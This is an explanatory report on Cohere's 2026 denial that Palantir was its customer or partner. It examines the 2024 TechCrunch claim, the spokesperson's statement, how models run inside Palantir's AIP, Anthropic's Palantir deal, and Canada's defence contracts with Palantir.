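# Cohere's denial of a partnership with Palantir

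## Who are Cohere and Palantir, and what would count as a partnership?

Cohere is a Toronto company that makes large language models, AI systems that learn from text and can then answer questions and write or process documents. Palantir is a US software company whose products combine and analyse data held by governments, armed forces and businesses. In 2026, Cohere denied that Palantir was its customer or partner, in response to social media posts that had resurfaced a December 2024 TechCrunch article. According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, the article claimed that Cohere was working with Palantir to deploy Cohere's models. Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst publicly denied any commercial relationship, and the company confirmed the denial to BetaKit.

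"Working with" can mean that two software companies share a client, a trial, a sales contract or a product, and in some of these cases neither pays the other. How far the denial contradicts the article depends on which arrangement the phrase refers to, and that depends on what each company sells.

### Cohere

Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Frosst founded Cohere in 2019. Gomez, the chief executive, had earlier co-written the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Cohere is less familiar to the public than OpenAI or Anthropic, partly by choice. It focuses more on businesses and governments than on consumers, according to the Agence France-Presse report *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026) in Digital Journal. Its text-generating models are called Command, and it also sells North, an AI product for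 use inside companies.

Cohere stands out largely because of where its models run. With an ordinary AI service, the customer sends text over the internet to the vendor's computers, which send back an answer. In a private deployment, the model runs on the customer's own servers or in an isolated part of a cloud. After the customer signs a contract, Cohere sends the components and the customer installs them, typically in less than a day according to Cohere's *Private deployments*. The customer then manages the machines. Cohere offers guidance and support, but the customer has to check that the hardware and drivers are compatible and install whatever the software needs.

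Customers can run Cohere's models privately in two ways. On-premises, the customer buys its own processors and servers, and can keep them physically disconnected from outside networks. In a virtual private cloud, the customer rents hardware from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft and runs the model in a closed-off section. In both cases, Cohere tells customers, "we have zero access to the data you process". That is a seller's assurance, though Cohere would have little means of reaching data on a machine with no outside connection.

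Private deployment seems to be most of Cohere's business. Sacra's *Cohere Earns 85% From Private Deployments*, an undated piece of investor research, puts it at about 85% of revenue and describes multi-year contracts instead of charges for each use. Cohere is privately held, so the figure is best read as an outside estimate.

The same feature lets Cohere sell "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country or organisation can keep running and control without depending on a foreign government's permission. An example of that dependence came in June 2026, when the US government cut off non-American users' access to Fable, a model made by the US company Anthropic (The Standard, *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears*, 2026). Cohere presents itself as the alternative to US suppliers, and *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* (Riehl, 2026)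 describes a surge of enquiries that month. Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke of the ability to "build, adopt, and govern AI on our own terms" when announcing a planned federal stake in the company of up to $1.6 billion (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026).

Cohere, a Canadian company, signed a merger agreement with the German AI company Aleph Alpha in September 2026. If regulators approve the merger, the combined firm will keep the Cohere name, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and employ more than 1,000 people.

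### Palantir

Palantir dates from 2003. Former founders of the payments company PayPal started it in the wake of the September 11 attacks, according to another Agence France-Presse report, in Digital Journal's *Palantir wants to 'defend the West,' but the West is wary* (2026). It first built software to help US intelligence agencies with counter-terrorism investigations. It later turned to commercial clients, which it says often had similar problems with their data.

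Palantir is now a large public company. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, shows 954 customers at the end of 2025 and revenue of about US$4.5 billion for the year. Government customers accounted for 54% of that revenue, and customers in the United States accounted for 74%. Palantir relies on large customers, with the top twenty bringing in an average of US$93.9 million each. Canada's Department of National Defence (DND) is a customer.

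Harrow Bay Water, a hypothetical Palantir customer, is a utility that keeps its pump inventory in one database, its repair records in a second and its crew schedules in a third. An engineer who wants to know which ageing pumps have no repair crew nearby must search all three and match the results by hand. Palantir's software combines the databases and maps their rows to things the utility recognises, such as pumps, repairs and crews, and the links between them. This map, which Palantir calls the Ontology, also covers actions, so the engineer who finds the pump could send out a crew from the same screen.

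The platform that Harrow Bay would use for this is Foundry, which combines and analyses an organisation's data. All of Palantir's commercial customers use it, as do many of its government ones. Gotham is the platform for military, intelligence and police users. It applies a similar approach to different material: it can bring together readings from many sensors in near real time, for example, and help analysts hand over their findings to the people who carry out a mission. (A further product, Apollo, installs and updates the others.)

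Palantir insists that it does not collect, mine or sell data, and that customers bring data they can already access. The Peak, a Canadian business newsletter, also writes that Palantir is not itself a surveillance company. Customers do gather the information, but the software can help them learn more from it. For example, a police force that links ten sets of records it already holds can learn things about a person that no single set would have shown.

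Cohere's business overlaps with Palantir's in the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which Palantir began deploying in 2023. AIP connects large language models (LLMs) to a customer's data and software. The Harrow Bay engineer could type the question about pumps in plain English, and the model could draft a work order for a person to approve. The models come from outside Palantir, which says AIP gives access to open-source models, commercial models and models that a customer hosts itself. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," its chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (2026). A company that makes models for businesses is therefore a natural supplier to Palantir or to Palantir's customers, and the two are easy to confuse.

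### What "working with" can cover

Suppose Harrow Bay Water wants a Cohere model to answer its engineers' questions, and Palantir is involved in some way. The table lists the five usual arrangements, though real contracts vary.

| Relation between Cohere and Palantir | What happens at Harrow Bay | Who signs with whom | Who pays whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier and customer | Harrow Bay buys a Palantir product and may never learn that a Cohere model is one of its parts | Cohere with Palantir; Palantir with Harrow Bay | Palantir pays Cohere for the model; Harrow Bay pays Palantir for the product |
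| Reseller | Harrow Bay picks Cohere's model by name from Palantir's price list | Cohere with Palantir, for the right to resell; Palantir with Harrow Bay | Harrow Bay pays Palantir, which keeps a share and passes on the rest |
| Formal partner | Cohere and Palantir offer Harrow Bay something they sell, integrate or develop together | Cohere with Palantir, on the joint work; Harrow Bay with one or both | Harrow Bay pays one or both; the partners may split the income or owe each other nothing |
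| Joint pilot for a third party | Harrow Bay asks both companies to help test the model on its repair records before it decides whether to buy | Harrow Bay with each company, on trial terms; Cohere and Palantir perhaps only a confidentiality agreement | Often nobody pays; otherwise Harrow Bay pays a trial fee |
| Two vendors with the same client | Harrow Bay buys a model from Cohere and Foundry from Palantir, and its own staff connect them | Harrow Bay with Cohere; Harrow Bay with Palantir | Harrow Bay pays each of them separately |

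Cohere could also be the customer, buying Palantir's software for its own use. It could then truthfully say "Palantir is not our customer," but not "we have no commercial relationship."

Cohere already reaches some clients through other companies' platforms. Cohere's *Deployment Options* directs customers to Oracle's cloud, where Oracle runs the models as a managed service, and to Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry catalogue, which is unrelated to Palantir's Foundry. These arrangements are close to resale because the client deals with a platform and gets a Cohere model through it. Palantir calls selling its own software through other organisations "channel sales", and lists this separately from its direct sales force and joint ventures.

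Companies tend to announce formal partnerships because they usually want customers to know about them. Anthropic partnered with Palantir in 2024, as Fortune notes, and Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, was still defending that work two years later, according to Constantin (2026), in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*. Cohere has also announced alliances. One of the latest is with the accounting and consulting firm PwC, which Stan (2026) covered in October in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*. The lack of any such announcement about Cohere and Palantir is some evidence against a formal partnership, but little evidence against a pilot or a shared client, which companies have less reason to publicise.

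Companies use the word "partnership" loosely. The Quebec AI institute Mila (2026) said in the headline of a news release that it and Cohere "partner", but the text below described plans to enter into a research collaboration. Cohere has called its merger with Aleph Alpha a "planned partnership", and Palantir writes of potential customers with whom it plans on "partnering". None of these is a partnership in the narrower sense that matters for Cohere's denial: an agreement between two companies to sell, integrate or develop products together.

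A pilot is the easiest of the five to mistake for something bigger. Engineers from both companies may work together at Harrow Bay to get Cohere's model running inside Palantir's software, and their work would look the same whether it was part of a ten-year alliance or a free trial. Such trials are a routine sales method. Palantir, for example, runs "bootcamps" in which a prospective customer sees AIP work on its own data within days. Cohere told BetaKit that its 2024 contact with Palantir was a short pilot that a prospective customer had requested and that brought in no revenue.

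Two vendors can share a client without dealing with each other. Cohere might not know that Harrow Bay had connected its model to Foundry, since it cannot see the data passing through a private deployment. But it could well find out, because it sends specialists to help fit each deployment to the customer's needs.

Cohere and Palantir are both partners of Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company. Cohere lists Fujitsu among its clients, and the two developed a Japanese-language model together. Palantir has what it calls a "strategic global partnership" with Fujitsu to build Foundry and AIP into Fujitsu's services. Neither agreement makes Cohere and Palantir partners of each other.

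## What was reported in 2024, and what did Cohere say in 2026?

BetaKit reported on 4 June 2026 that TechCrunch, a US technology news site, had based its December 2024 claim about Cohere and Palantir on a video that Palantir had posted. The video reportedly showed an engineer from Cohere discussing deployments of its models with a Palantir customer. The video is no longer available, and BetaKit does not say who took it down or when.

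Palantir's AIP depends on models from other companies. Palantir therefore had reason to post footage of an outside engineer as publicity, whether the work was a trial or a permanent installation. Cohere probably knew about the video, since engineers seldom appear in another company's publicity without their employer's consent. The two companies therefore probably dealt with each other rather than merely sharing a client.

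### From "working with" to "partnership"

The Canadian business press had reported the link by June 2025. Hemmadi (2025) wrote in *Cohere had contract with Canadian cyber intelligence agency, documents reveal*, an article in The Logic, that Palantir had "reportedly" made Cohere's models available to its customers. The summary at the top of the article stated without qualification that Cohere had recently "partnered with two major software suppliers" to the US Defense Department. The only companies named in the article that fit this description are Palantir and Second Front Systems. Cohere had announced an agreement with Second Front the week before, but Hemmadi cites no announcement about Palantir.

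When Cohere declined to comment for that article, the subject was its contract with the intelligence agency, not Palantir. The article was later updated with information about Cohere's lobbying, but it has no correction about Palantir. Cohere may have seen nothing to correct, or may not have bothered to dispute one sentence in a story about something else.

By May 2026 at least one writer was treating the partnership as an established fact. On 12 May, Fournier (2026) published *Cohere and Palantir's AI Partnership Raises Surveillance Concerns in Canada*, a long commentary that the feed aggregator Feedbagel labels as opinion. According to Feedbagel's summary, Fournier accuses Cohere of involvement in mass surveillance infrastructure aimed at Canadian citizens and businesses. Fournier links the company to a "digital control grid" of digital IDs, online age checks and central bank digital currencies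 (electronic money issued by a central bank), and expects governments to connect these systems and use them to monitor what everyone does online.

The summary contains no evidence for these allegations. It cites no contract, document or named source, and no example of a Cohere model being used to watch Canadians. The two passages it quotes are mostly predictions about what digital IDs and currencies will do, and neither mentions Cohere. The full essay, which Feedbagel estimates takes half an hour to read, may include more. Proof of a partnership would not establish the surveillance claim, which would require evidence that a particular system containing Cohere's model processes particular people's data. Cohere's denial does not disprove that claim either, because a company can take part in surveillance without Palantir.

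In the last week of May, about two weeks after the essay, several social media posts mentioned a connection between Cohere and Palantir. The essay may not have prompted them, since BetaKit attributes the speculation to the old TechCrunch report and does not mention Fournier. The posts also can't have been a reaction to the news of how much DND had paid Palantir, which broke the following week.

Nick Frosst answered the posts with a public denial, and Cohere confirmed the denial to BetaKit on Tuesday 2 June, two days before BetaKit published its article. The article's subheading refers to "reports of a partnership", but by BetaKit's account TechCrunch had claimed only that Cohere was "working with" Palantir. Over eighteen months of retelling, "working with" had become "partnership", and Cohere denied the partnership.

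### Lastovica's statement, clause by clause

Cohere's fullest account is an emailed statement from a spokesperson, Kyle Lastovica, which BetaKit quotes in part.

Lastovica's statement that "Palantir is not a customer or partner" is in the present tense and covers June 2026. Lastovica does not say that Palantir never was either. "Customer" rules out Palantir paying Cohere for a model, whether for its own use or to put into a product. "Partner" rules out joint sales or development, and probably resale as well, since software companies commonly call their resellers partners. The broad meaning of "partner" makes the denial stronger because it excludes more arrangements.

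The sentence does not rule out a client of both companies connecting their products, or Cohere buying Palantir's software. Only Frosst's broader denial excludes that purchase. But BetaKit paraphrases Frosst in the past tense instead of quoting him, so it is unclear whether he meant only the present or 2024 too. Even if he meant both, he might not consider an unpaid trial "commercial".

Lastovica wrote that the story "dates back nearly two years", but TechCrunch had published it about eighteen months earlier. "Nearly two years" would better describe the pilot if it took place in mid-2024, and Lastovica may have confused the two dates. This small error could mislead readers about the order of events, because a story from the summer of 2024 might have appeared during the pilot, while the December story could have appeared months after the pilot ended.

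According to Lastovica, Cohere had taken part in a "short-term pilot arranged at the request of a prospective customer". This is the main concession, since it means the TechCrunch story had some basis. Palantir's name does not appear in the quote, and its role is clear only because Lastovica was responding to a story about Palantir. It is also unclear from the quote who arranged the pilot. The customer might have asked Cohere to work with Palantir's software, or asked Palantir for a Cohere model. In either case the idea came from the customer, which fits a trial better than a sales alliance planned by the two companies.

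"Prospective customer" most likely means an outside organisation that was thinking of buying from Cohere. It could conceivably mean Palantir itself, testing a model before deciding whether to pay for it, but that would be an odd way to describe Palantir in a statement about Palantir. It also fits poorly with a video in which the engineer was reportedly talking to one of Palantir's customers.

The pilot "did not move forward", meaning that it did not lead to a purchase or a longer project. Lastovica does not say who decided against it. By Cohere's account, such an outcome is unusual. In *Can AI Do Good?* (2026), Maclean's asked Frosst about an MIT study's finding that 95% of workplace pilots of generative AI fail, and he replied that Cohere's record was closer to the inverse. He was comparing deployments that went into production with those that got stuck at the demonstration stage, and he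 did not say whether he was counting very short trials like this one.

The pilot also "generated no revenue", which rules out a trial fee for Cohere and supports Frosst's claim that there was no commercial relationship. There could still have been a contract, because companies often sign a confidentiality agreement or a temporary licence before a free trial, and Lastovica's description would be true of such a trial. The statement also doesn't cover Palantir's income. If the organisation already paid Palantir for its software, it would have kept paying during the pilot.

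Finally, the pilot "concluded shortly after it began in 2024". The year refers only to when the pilot began, so it could have started in December and ended in January 2025. BetaKit says the pilot was from "several years ago", which makes it sound older than it was. Even if it began on January 1, 2024, that was less than two and a half years before Lastovica wrote.

### Do the report and the denial conflict?

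TechCrunch's claim is about 2024 and Lastovica's denial is about 2026, so both can be true. It is harder to tell whether a short, unpaid pilot is enough to explain what TechCrunch reported, or whether there was more to the relationship. The table sets out the main possibilities.

| What happened | Was TechCrunch right in December 2024? | Was Cohere right in June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot was still running when TechCrunch published, and ended soon afterwards | Yes | Yes |
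| The pilot was already over, but Palantir's video was still online | Right about the past, but out of date | Yes |
| An organisation bought from both companies, and Cohere's engineer helped it connect the products | Only in a loose sense of "working with" | Yes, though the pilot would not be the whole story |
| Cohere and Palantir had a resale or partnership agreement that has since ended | Yes | Yes about the present, but the explanation would leave out the most important fact |
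| The video showed only a demonstration or sales talk, and TechCrunch took it for joint work on deployments | No | Yes |
| Cohere still supplies Palantir or has a partnership with it | Yes | No |

The accounts seem to differ about the customer. The engineer in the video was reportedly talking to a "Palantir customer", while Lastovica refers to a "prospective customer". One organisation could easily be both. Suppose Harrow Bay Water, the hypothetical utility, already pays for Foundry and asks to try a Cohere model on its repair records. It is then Palantir's customer and Cohere's prospective customer. A Cohere engineer explains to the utility's staff how the model would run, Palantir films the conversation, and a reporter who watches the video concludes that Cohere is working with Palantir. A month later, Harrow Bay decides not to buy the model. There is no proof that this happened in 2024,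 but it would explain both descriptions without anyone having lied.

The accounts may also differ on the number of projects, since BetaKit refers to "deployments" and Lastovica to a single pilot. Several deployments would suggest an established business. However, BetaKit was summarizing TechCrunch's description of a video, and either outlet could have introduced the plural. The engineer might also have been talking about deployments in general, as people do in sales meetings, while working on only one.

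The simplest explanation is that a pilot was running or had recently ended in December 2024, which fits the video, the customer and the lack of any announced agreement. A resale agreement that later lapsed would fit most of the same facts. That possibility would damage Cohere's account most, because Lastovica offered the pilot as the explanation for the TechCrunch story, and a reader would reasonably conclude that there had been nothing else. Hemmadi's sentence about Palantir making the models available to its customers sounds more like resale than a trial, but it is not independent evidence of an agreement, because "reportedly" signals that Hemmadi was passing on someone else's claim.

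It is less plausible that Cohere was simply lying about the present, because Palantir, or any customer with the relevant contract, could expose a false denial. It would have been safer for Cohere to decline to comment, as it had a year earlier about its intelligence agency contract. Instead, a co-founder and a spokesperson both denied the relationship on the record. This doesn't prove the denial true, since it comes from the company with the most to gain from it, but no contract, invoice or product listing has come to light that contradicts it.

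Without the footage, nobody can also rule out that TechCrunch misread the video. But Cohere did not accuse TechCrunch of inventing the story, and Lastovica explained it by pointing to a real project. By Cohere's own account, then, it was fair to say that the company worked with Palantir for a short time in 2024. If Cohere's denial is true, it was wrong to say in May 2026 that the two were partners.

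Cohere knows more about its contracts than about where its models are running, because it cannot see into private deployments. Frosst told Maclean's in the same interview that Cohere cannot shut one off either. BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?* (2026) adds that Cohere does not control how customers use its models and has recently open-sourced several of them, so outsiders can download and run them. Someone could therefore be using a Cohere model alongside Palantir's software today without making the denial false.

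### What is still unknown

Nobody has publicly identified the prospective customer, which could say what the two companies did during the pilot. A bank, a government department and an arms maker would each raise different questions in Canada. Cohere may owe the customer confidentiality, as suppliers often do after a trial.

It is also unclear whether Cohere and Palantir signed anything with each other. A licence allowing Palantir to offer Cohere's model to other customers would be significant even if it never produced any revenue, while a confidentiality agreement would matter little.

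BetaKit also does not give a month for either the pilot or the video, so it is unclear whether the work TechCrunch described was still going on or had already stopped.

Cohere has not explained why the pilot ended. The customer might have found the model too expensive or not good enough, or its plans might have changed. Frosst told Maclean's that workplace AI projects can fail because of cost, or because companies try to use consumer models that do not meet their privacy requirements. He was not talking about this pilot, but cost is the more likely of those two reasons here because Cohere sells to businesses and stresses privacy.

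Cohere's denial in 2026 concerned what the company was doing at the time and left open what it might do later. Lastovica did not criticise Palantir or say that Cohere would refuse to work with it, so the denial does not show that Cohere objected to Palantir on principle. In February 2025, a couple of months after the TechCrunch report, Frosst had said he was comfortable with clients from any industry as long as they followed Cohere's terms of use, according to Hemmadi.

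It is uncertain whether Cohere disputed the report before 2026. Lastovica was happy to clarify the matter "once and for all", which suggests the question had come up before, though Frosst's exchange the previous week would be enough to explain the phrase. An earlier correction would make the company's account more convincing. If Cohere didn't issue one, it may have been embarrassed, but it is just as possible that few people cared about the story until the posts revived it.

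BetaKit asked Palantir for comment and sent Cohere a follow-up email asking why the pilot had not gone ahead and how the company chooses whom to work with. On 25 August, nearly twelve weeks after publication, the article still included no answer from either company.

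## Can a model run on Palantir's software without a partnership?

A company's model can run inside Palantir's software even if that company has never signed an agreement with Palantir. AIP, the Palantir product that connects language models to a customer's data, works with models that Palantir supplies and models that customers bring themselves. When a customer brings its own model, Palantir needs an agreement only with the customer.

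Palantir's *Bring your own model to AIP* recommends that customers bring a model only if they cannot use Palantir's selection for legal or compliance reasons, or if they have a specially trained or otherwise unique model. A Canadian organisation that had to keep its AI under Canadian control might have such a reason to bring a Cohere model.

### Models that Palantir supplies

Palantir gets some of these models directly from their developers and others through a cloud company, such as OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure. It also runs some itself, such as Meta's Llama, because Meta publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

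Palantir's *Model Catalog* says new models start as "experimental". Palantir promotes them to "stable" once they can handle enough requests, work in all AIP applications and are available in enough regions. Each customer's administrators choose which models their staff can use. Palantir's *AIP architecture* says outside providers don't keep or train on the data customers send them through this service.

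On 19 November 2026, the availability table in Palantir's *Supported LLMs* contained no Cohere model. The introduction names xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and the table also includes Nvidia's Nemotron and several Chinese models, among them DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. Palantir lets programmers call the models it supplies using request formats from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, but not Cohere's.

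Cohere's absence from the table is consistent with its denial, since a regular supplier to Palantir would normally be listed. Cohere could still have a private arrangement with Palantir for one client, because Palantir warns that its offerings may differ between customers. Palantir customers could also be using Cohere models they brought themselves, since the table covers only what Palantir offers.

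The table also changes quickly. On 11 November, Palantir listed five models from the hosting company Fireworks. Eight days later, all five were gone and three new Gemini models from Google had appeared. A table from November 2026 is therefore weak evidence about June, when Cohere issued its denial, and weaker evidence about December 2024. The examples in *Model Catalog* look older, since they include GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. They don't include Cohere either, but they are only examples.

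A Cohere model on Palantir's software would not prove a partnership. Palantir offers a DeepSeek model through Amazon. Yet its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says Palantir does not use DeepSeek itself and just lets commercial customers choose, as Constantin reported. Cohere sells through Azure, so Palantir could in principle offer a Cohere model by dealing only with Microsoft.

The table's "Model Provider" column would be more useful evidence. It lists Anthropic's model, Claude, under Anthropic as well as under Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which suggests that Palantir also buys it directly from Anthropic. If the column listed Cohere as a provider, Palantir would probably be its customer, and Cohere's statement that Palantir is not a customer would be hard to defend.

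### Models that customers bring

A customer can connect AIP to a model running somewhere else, or run the model inside Palantir's platform. Palantir calls both kinds "registered models".

To use a model running elsewhere, the customer connects to it through the provider's API, a set of rules for sending requests from one program to another. According to Palantir's *Models backed by REST API sources*, the customer enters the provider's web address and login details, then permits Foundry to export data to the provider. The permission is necessary because each question, and any records attached to it, leaves Foundry for the provider's computers. The provider bills the customer directly, and Palantir adds no platform fee.

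Running the model inside the platform takes more work. The customer puts it in a compute module, a packaged program that can contain the customer's own code or someone else's. Palantir's *Models backed by compute modules* describes the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The customer packages the model's weights with a model server, a program that receives questions and returns the model's answers. Two common servers are vLLM and Ollama. The package has to meet a few technical rules in Palantir's *Containers*, such as running on a standard type of Linux machine without full administrator rights. The customer then uploads it to Foundry.
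2. The server has to accept requests in a format that AIP supports. vLLM and Ollama do this by default. The customer also labels the package with the port, the numbered channel on which the server listens for requests.
3. The customer starts at least one copy of the server. An administrator registers it in Palantir's settings, enters the model's name and declares what it can do, such as calling other software tools. Some AIP applications need particular abilities.
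4. The administrator sets limits on how much the organisation and each user can ask per minute. By default, a single project can use up to 70% of the organisation's allowance. The administrator also chooses which staff can use the model, and can restrict the data it receives.
5. The model now appears in the same menu as the ones Palantir supplies. An employee building an application selects it, and the application sends it questions and displays the answers.

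The model's developer has no part in these steps, but the customer needs the weights and the right to use them. If the developer's request format is unusual, the customer can write a compute module that translates it.

Palantir withholds some features from registered models, including its built-in assistant, AIP Assist, because it relies on tests of the models it supplies and cannot guarantee good results from unfamiliar ones. Palantir would be more likely to test a formal partner's models.

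Customers do run models this way. In *Federation layer, Self-hosting of LLMs & Routing*, a thread on Palantir's community forum, a user describes deploying a small model with vLLM and complains that the weights have to reload every time the server starts, which takes five to ten minutes. This sounds like ordinary engineering by a customer, with no sign of a partnership between Palantir and the model's developer.

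A compute module can also run on-premise or on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. A model on an air-gapped network can still answer questions because its weights and server are on that network. Users there can't send questions to an outside provider, so the customer has to host the model itself and carry in any new version. Palantir's *Self-host models with AIP* still described this kind of self-hosting as a beta feature in July 2026.

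Palantir introduced the current registration system in March 2026. An older method preceded it, but the documentation describes the software as of 2026, so it doesn't show how anyone connected a Cohere model during the 2024 pilot.

### A bank with a Cohere model

Suppose Aldermoor Bank, a hypothetical Canadian lender, keeps its business loan files in Foundry. It wants a model to summarise each file and point out missing documents. The bank already has a Cohere model under a private deployment contract, and this example assumes the licence allows the bank to run it on another company's platform. Its engineers package the model as a compute module and register it in AIP.

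The bank has one contract with Cohere for the model and another with Palantir for Foundry and AIP, so Cohere and Palantir need no contract with each other. Palantir signs a data protection agreement before it processes personal data for a customer, according to Palantir's *AIP security and privacy*, so the bank would have one too.

The bank pays Cohere for the licence and Palantir for the software. It may also owe Palantir for computing. Palantir's *Compute module usage and pricing* gives the charge for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, in units called compute-seconds:

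GPUs per copy × number of copies × usage rate × seconds running

The default rate for an Nvidia H100 GPU is 4.7 compute-seconds per second. If Aldermoor runs one copy of the model on two H100s all day, it uses 2 × 1 × 4.7 × 86,400 = 812,160 compute-seconds, before any charge for ordinary processors. The price of those compute-seconds depends on the bank's contract. Usage continues to accrue overnight, because a registered model needs at least one active copy even when nobody is using it.

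Palantir can therefore make money from a Cohere model without paying Cohere or receiving anything from it. Cohere could also earn more if the bank liked the results and bought a larger licence, even though neither company would be the other's customer.

When a loan officer opens a file, AIP sends the relevant text to the model and displays its summary. Cohere receives neither the text nor the summary unless the bank sends them, for example in a support request. Palantir's access depends on where Foundry runs. Palantir manages the systems that hold the loan files if it hosts Foundry in a cloud, but it cannot reach the files from outside if the bank runs everything on an air-gapped network.

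The bank also has to control what the model can read. The bank's administrator can write a data policy for the Cohere model, but that policy completely replaces the bank's general one for AIP models. If the administrator chose "allow any data", the general restrictions would no longer apply to the Cohere model, including any meant to keep some client records away from every model.

Cohere has its own reason to care about this setup, because the package contains its weights, which are among its most valuable property, and the bank has uploaded them to another company's platform. A cautious bank would ask Cohere first, and Cohere might send an engineer to help. Cohere would then know about the connection and have agreed to it, but it would still have no agreement with Palantir.

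Small changes to the example would alter the relationship between the two companies:

| Change to the example | What Palantir would be to Cohere |
|---|---|
| A Cohere engineer helps the bank start the model server | Another vendor with the same client |
| Engineers from both companies fix the connection under a confidentiality agreement | Still another vendor, unless the agreement covers more than secrecy |
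| Palantir pays Cohere for the model and includes it in AIP | A customer |
| Cohere lets Palantir sell the model to other banks | A reseller |
| The companies agree to develop a loan product together | A partner |
| The companies agree to sell their products to other banks together | A partner |

The bank's staff might not notice any of these changes, because only the contracts would differ, and the staff never see those. They would pick the same model from the same menu and get the same summaries. Someone watching a video of an engineer at work couldn't tell the difference either.

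### How Anthropic's agreement differed

On 7 November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. It gave US intelligence and defence agencies access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside AIP. Palantir hosted Claude in an environment accredited for classified government work, with support from AWS. Claude had become available there earlier that month.

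At Aldermoor, the customer chose the model, installed it and connected it to Palantir's software. Anthropic, Palantir and AWS, by contrast, assembled their service themselves and offered it to a class of customers. Executives from all three promoted it in the announcement, and Sankar called Palantir the "first industry partner" to bring Claude into classified environments. As part of his sales pitch, he also described a US insurer that had used Claude and AIP to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours.

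The announcement does not say who paid whom or how the companies divided any income. Even a well-publicised partnership can keep its finances private, so the lack of known payments between Cohere and Palantir proves little. The lack of an announced joint offer is better evidence that they were not partners.

TechCrunch published its report on Cohere about a month after this announcement. Readers who remembered the Anthropic deal may have assumed that Cohere had a similar one, but Cohere's known work with Palantir is much smaller.

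The Anthropic partnership also made Palantir dependent on its model supplier, which the bank example does not. *Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision* (Holmes, Muppidi and colleagues, 2026) reported that by March 2026, Anthropic had served the US government through Palantir for more than a year. Claude was part of Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that the Pentagon uses. Anthropic and the Pentagon then fell out over Anthropic's demand that nobody use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred it from government contracts, which left Palantir with a banned supplier in a military product. If Cohere had a similar dispute with a regulator, Aldermoor could switch off the model for its own staff without affecting Palantir's other customers.

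On 12 March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that its products "are integrated with Anthropic" and would probably be integrated with other language models in future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). Karp was probably referring to the government products affected by the dispute, since AIP already worked with models from several companies. The remark did not mention Cohere, and a model can be integrated without a partnership. Palantir could add an openly available model under that model's public licence, or use a commercial one through a cloud company.

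By October, other models had replaced Claude at the Pentagon. Sankar said that the change had no operational impact and that the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open models such as Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He did not name Cohere among the suppliers. In an interview published in late October, Sankar said that Palantir and Anthropic still work together, and Claude models remained in Palantir's table in November.

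Sankar said in the same interview that Palantir has put a lot of work since the dispute into letting customers swap models safely. The easier swapping becomes, the less a model's presence on Palantir's software indicates a partnership with its maker, because a customer can add or replace a model without the two companies negotiating.

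## Why was a link to Palantir contentious in Canada?

In the week that Cohere denied any tie to Palantir, Palantir was already in the Canadian news because journalists had found that the Department of National Defence had spent $46.8 million on a Palantir contract that it had presented to Parliament as worth $14.4 million. Two days after Cohere confirmed its denial, the federal government published a strategy that promised to buy Canadian AI. Cohere sells itself as an alternative to US suppliers, so a partnership with one of the most controversial could have embarrassed both Cohere and the government.

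### What DND bought

DND's dealings with Palantir began with a trial. On 28 March 2019, it signed a one-year contract worth $997,434 (amounts are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise) for Gotham, which the Government of Canada's *Contract Details* lists as the "Palantir Intelligence Processing Tool". The Canadian Special Operations Forces Command, whose units handle counter-terrorism and hostage rescue, tested the software. The Logic reported in 2019 that special forces personnel ran it themselves, with on-site help from Palantir when needed, but the command would not say what it planned to use Gotham for.

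The trial contract ended on 27 March 2020, and DND signed a much larger one the same day. It was initially worth about $14.4 million, according to The Deep Dive's *Canada Spent $46.8 Million on Secret Palantir Contract for Special Forces*. DND then amended it 12 times in five years, adding software support, specialised services, more military users and travel for Palantir staff outside the Ottawa region. The twelfth amendment, in March 2025, added $5.8 million and brought the total to about $44.4 million, roughly three times the original value.

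DND told the Investigative Journalism Foundation (IJF), a Canadian news organisation, that it had spent $46.8 million on this contract, $2.4 million more than the amended value it had agreed to pay. Sales tax could explain the gap if only one of the figures includes it. A later amendment could also explain it, because the $44.4 million value dates from October 2025 and the spending figure from spring 2026, according to IJF passages quoted in The Canary's *Canadian special forces Palantir deal reveals decay of Western ‘democracy’* (2026).

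DND also tried Foundry on and off between May 2022 and March 2024 to evaluate its data processing. It no longer uses the platform.

In June 2025 DND ordered a one-year "data integration and analytics platform subscription" for a little over $3.7 million. It used a supply arrangement, a standing agreement that lets departments buy from approved companies on terms settled in advance. Palantir's Canadian subsidiary holds at least two such arrangements. CanadaBuys' *TBIPS SA* records one for computer services, and its *Accelerating Backlog Resolution with Intelligent Automation and Augmentation* records one for data analysis software. Both are listed at zero value because an arrangement commits no money until a department orders something. The software arrangement matches DND's order more closely, but neither notice mentions the order.

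Then, on 13 July 2026, the IJF reported another purchase in *Defence department to buy Palantir software for $7.4 million each year* (Vescera and Clarke, 2026). The government said Palantir's software supports the air force's rescue operations.

| Contract | Value | Reported spending |
|---|---|---|
| Gotham trial for the special forces, March 2019 to March 2020 | $997,434 | None reported |
| Gotham for the special forces, from March 2020 | $14.4 million at signing; about $44.4 million by October 2025 | $46.8 million by spring 2026 |
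| Data platform subscription, June 2025 to June 2026 | $3.7 million | None reported |
| Palantir software, reported in July 2026 | $7.4 million a year | None reported |

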